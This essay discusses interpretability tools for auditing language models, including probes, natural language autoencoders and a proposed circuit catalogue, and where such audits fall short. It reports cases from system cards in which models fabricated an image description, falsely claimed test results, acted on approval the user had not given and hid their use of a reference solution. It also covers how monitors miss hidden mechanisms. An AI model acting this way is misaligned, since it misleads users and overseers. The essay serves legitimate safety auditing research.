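Developers publish a system card with each major model to report how they tested it. In February 2026, Anthropic tried attribution graphs, activation oracles and autoencoder features as tools for investigating Claude Opus 4.6. According to the third-party summary *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of a snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview.

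By June, the main tools had changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same weights, covers two of them. The first is a set of probes, simple classifiers that each test for one property in the activations. Anthropic trained probes for concerns chosen beforehand, including dishonesty and reward hacking, and ran them on every transcript during most of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A Claude-based system grouped and filtered the highest-scoring transcripts, and people reviewed the most worrying ones.

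The second tool, a natural language autoencoder, translates an activation into a short English description. A Claude-based investigator used these descriptions to look for mismatches between the model's internal state and its stated reasoning. In one case, the model described an image in detail although it had received only a placeholder, and the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned fabrication. Anthropic cautions that the tool can hallucinate, and that a description shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is acting on that concept.

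Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, sorts similar findings into ten patterns, including leaving out a caveat that the model considers important and acting as if the user had approved something they had not. In one example, the model rewrote a computer opponent for a game and reported that one version had won in its test runs, though it could not run code. Anyone could have caught the false claim from the transcript, but the internal readings added evidence that the model knew it was false.

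The procedure and the list of things to look for carried over between these models. Autoencoders and probes are harder to reuse, because each learns the directions of a particular model. All the internal readings for Mythos 5.1 came from an early snapshot, so even applying them to the released version of the same model assumes that later training changed little that matters. The switch from autoencoder features to English descriptions is also a problem for a catalogue, because an entry that identified a circuit only by its features in one autoencoder would already need translating.

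### Copying a direction to another model

A probe computes a score such as

w · x + b

where x is the activation vector, w is a direction learned from labelled examples and b is a constant. It flags the input if the score is high enough. Suppose a second model has the same features but a rotated activation space, so that x becomes Rx. The probe that works there is Rw, since (Rw) · (Rx) = w · x. An auditor who copied w unchanged would be using an almost unrelated direction. In a space of 8,000 dimensions, the cosine similarity between w and a random rotation of it is typically about 1/√8,000, or 0.01.

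The auditor can get around this either by running both models on the same text and fitting the rotation, or by training a new probe on the same labelled examples. The second option requires less similarity between the models, but it reuses only the examples, not the probe. Steering directions have the same limitation, including those that control refusals or broadly misaligned behaviour. An auditor can reasonably start by copying the direction itself only when the models descend from the same weights.

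A recipe can also produce a direction that doesn't have the intended effect. Sheshadri and colleagues tested two steering tools, each of which subtracted one set of activations from another. Using the difference between confessions and ordinary answers helped the agent on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The other tool, which used the difference between honest and dishonest answers, cut the agent's overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have.

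A probe for boredom in Mythos 5 flagged a transcript in which the model had found the reference solution to a coding task and used it without telling the user. The flag was useful, but the probe's label did not explain it. If a catalogue had listed this probe as a boredom detector, an auditor might have dismissed the match as harmless.

A report that a probe "transfers" should specify whether the direction, a fitted map or only the procedure for building the probe carried over. It should also give the hit and false-alarm rates on the new model, along with the results for a random direction. The audits described here do not provide that comparison across independently trained models, and average success rates for a whole auditing agent are a poor substitute.

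### The nearest things to a catalogue

The closest public resource to a circuit catalogue is Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse features and attribution graphs from various models. Neuronpedia announced in November 2025 that it had added Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b, and in January 2026 it announced new collaborations with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and others.

Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, introduced a review of circuit research written jointly by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. The review covers circuit tracing and cross-layer transcoders, the sparse replacement networks researchers use to build attribution graphs. The organisations also released open transcoders, code for training more, and software for making the graphs.

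These resources supply different parts of a catalogue entry:

| Resource | What it provides | What an entry would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Features on Neuronpedia | labels and examples for the features of one model's dictionary | a rule for recognising each feature in other models |
| Attribution graphs | how features influenced one another on one prompt | evidence from other prompts and other models |
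| Open transcoders and graph software | a common way of making graphs | agreement on when two graphs match |
| CircuitKIT | circuits in a common file format, with diagnostics and baselines | a description that doesn't depend on one model's components |
| AuditBench | models with known behaviours | the circuits behind those behaviours |

None of them is a catalogue that someone could apply to an unexamined model. The most serious gap is probably the missing record of models in which researchers looked for a circuit and did not find it.

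AuditBench's makers know the right answer for every model, an advantage the others lack. A similar set of language models with known circuits would let researchers measure how often a recognition rule fails. The networks that Sun and Toneva wrote by hand are a start, but they only check lists of ten numbers.

### Four uses, from least to most demanding

Auditors could get some value from a catalogue well before it was complete. The easiest benefit is a common vocabulary, which only requires each entry to have a clear definition and an agreed test. The ten patterns for Mythos 5.1 could be a starting point, though so far they are one company's descriptions of its own models.

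Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, shows why definitions matter. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines how Anthropic measured it in Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the interpretability readings connected the model's awareness to a concrete choice. cheema complains that the wording leaves the prevalence of evaluation awareness unclear, and that Anthropic hardly estimates how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. Another developer could use the same term for a figure that measures something quite different.

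The same measure illustrates a second use, comparing a model with its predecessors. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are comparable only if the tools detect cases equally well in each model. If the true share were 50% in both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.2, tools that detected 64% of the cases in the first and 86% in the second would produce the reported 32% and 43%. A catalogue could reduce this problem by including reference tests, such as inputs on which a known circuit should be active, so that auditors could calibrate their tools on each model.

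Comparison is easiest when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. This method doesn't need a catalogue, but a catalogue would add an explanation of what the changed parts do.

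Recognising a known mechanism requires much more. The entry needs an intervention test, as any entry should, and the recognition rule needs error rates measured on models not used to develop it. Induction heads probably come closest to meeting these conditions, but they are a normal part of language models and no cause for concern. Nobody has a comparable entry for a harmful mechanism such as concealing an objective.

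Flagging unfamiliar structure is the most demanding use of a catalogue, because it works only if the catalogue already covers nearly all ordinary structure. If about 35% of an autoencoder's features are unique to one training run, as in Paulo and Belrose's comparison, more than 11,000 features in a dictionary of 33,000 would look unfamiliar for that reason alone. An auditor would not know which to investigate first. Restricting the search to features that recur across several autoencoders would help, but might also exclude a rare feature that matters.

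### How much a match or a clean result is worth

Suppose 1% of models contain a certain harmful mechanism. A test from the catalogue detects it in 90% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have the mechanism and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 that don't. The chance that a flagged model really has the mechanism is

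90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

That is a good reason to investigate, since the chance was only 1% before the test, but it is not enough for a verdict. A second test with the same error rates would leave 81 real cases and about 25 false ones, raising the chance to 77%. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests rely on the same autoencoder, a misleading feature could make both wrong.

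The example so far assumes that the catalogue describes every form the mechanism can take. Networks can often do the same job in several ways, as transformers and Mamba do when they recall paired symbols. Suppose the catalogue covers the forms found in 60% of the affected models, and the test misses all the others. It now detects only 54 of the 100 cases. Of the 10,000 models, 9,451 get a clean result, and 46 of those have the mechanism:

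46 / 9,451 ≈ 0.5%

The clean result has cut the risk only from 1% to about half that. Lower coverage also makes a match less meaningful, because the number of false alarms stays the same:

| Share of cases the catalogue covers | Chance that a match is real | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 15% | 0.1% |

Improving the test would change this little, because at 60% coverage even a test that made no mistakes on the forms it covers would leave a 0.4% risk after a clean result. Finding the missing forms would help more. To estimate coverage, researchers could have a separate team build models with the mechanism, without seeing the catalogue, and then count how many the catalogue recognises. The estimate would still depend on whether those models resemble those from ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues have the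 same concern about their own models, whose deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find.

A larger catalogue also produces more false alarms. If it has 100 entries, each with a 5% false alarm rate, a harmless model will trigger five of them on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that it triggers none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. To keep the chance of any false alarm to 5%, each entry would need a rate of about 0.05%.

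Such a low rate is also hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that a test's false alarm rate is below 5%, researchers would have to run it on 59 harmless models without a false alarm. For a rate of 0.05%, they would need about 6,000. Models from the same family give less information than independent ones, so the real requirement would be higher. Auditors would probably do better to use the catalogue to rank suspicions and then test the most serious ones by intervention.

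### Speed against misplaced attention

A catalogue could still be useful despite these limits, because auditors have little time and looking up a circuit is quicker than working it out again. Shared entries would also make audits easier to compare, because two teams that ran the same test could tell whether they disagreed about the model or only about the method. Even a match that is probably false can be worth checking if the check takes an hour and a real match would indicate a serious problem.

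But a list of known problems can draw attention away from unknown ones. This happened in experiments with AuditBench that used Petri, a tool that holds conversations with a model from a prepared set of scenarios. When the agent could read summaries of those conversations, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of these runs, the agent used its questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised otherwise.

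This helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. The agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. For a model that withheld information to protect animals, the agent's successes fell from 60 to 37. Its overall success rate dropped from 35.5% to 30.9%. Petri's scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so the agent did worse partly because it relied on a list made for another purpose. A catalogue of circuits would be another such list, and its first entries would probably be the circuits researchers found easiest to recognise.

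One safeguard is to have some auditors work without the catalogue and compare their findings with those of auditors who use it. Another is to report a clean result with the number of entries checked and their estimated coverage, so that nobody reads "no known harmful circuits" as "no harmful circuits". A successful match can also give false reassurance. A circuit that supports honest answers in one model may do something else in the model being audited, or other parts of that model may override it. Auditors would need to test a reassuring match by intervention, just as they would an alarming one.

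### What audits can establish now

One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that pervades its behaviour without anyone having noticed. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an examination of the training it used and its alignment assessment. The argument from earlier models depends on how similar the new ones are. A circuit catalogue could strengthen that argument by showing that old and new models use the same mechanisms, or weaken it by revealing a difference.

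METR, which evaluates the risks of AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

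An incomplete catalogue helps least with that last doubt, which is about missed cases. Audits today can find particular problems and sometimes show that a model's internal state conflicts with its words. But finding nothing is not yet strong evidence that a model is safe, and as models become more capable, the limits on what they can do will provide less reassurance.

Jurkovic and colleagues also worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company had the right to veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. The reviewers expect different terms in future. A shared catalogue would not have helped them check the claims themselves this time, because every test in it would require access to the model's activations.
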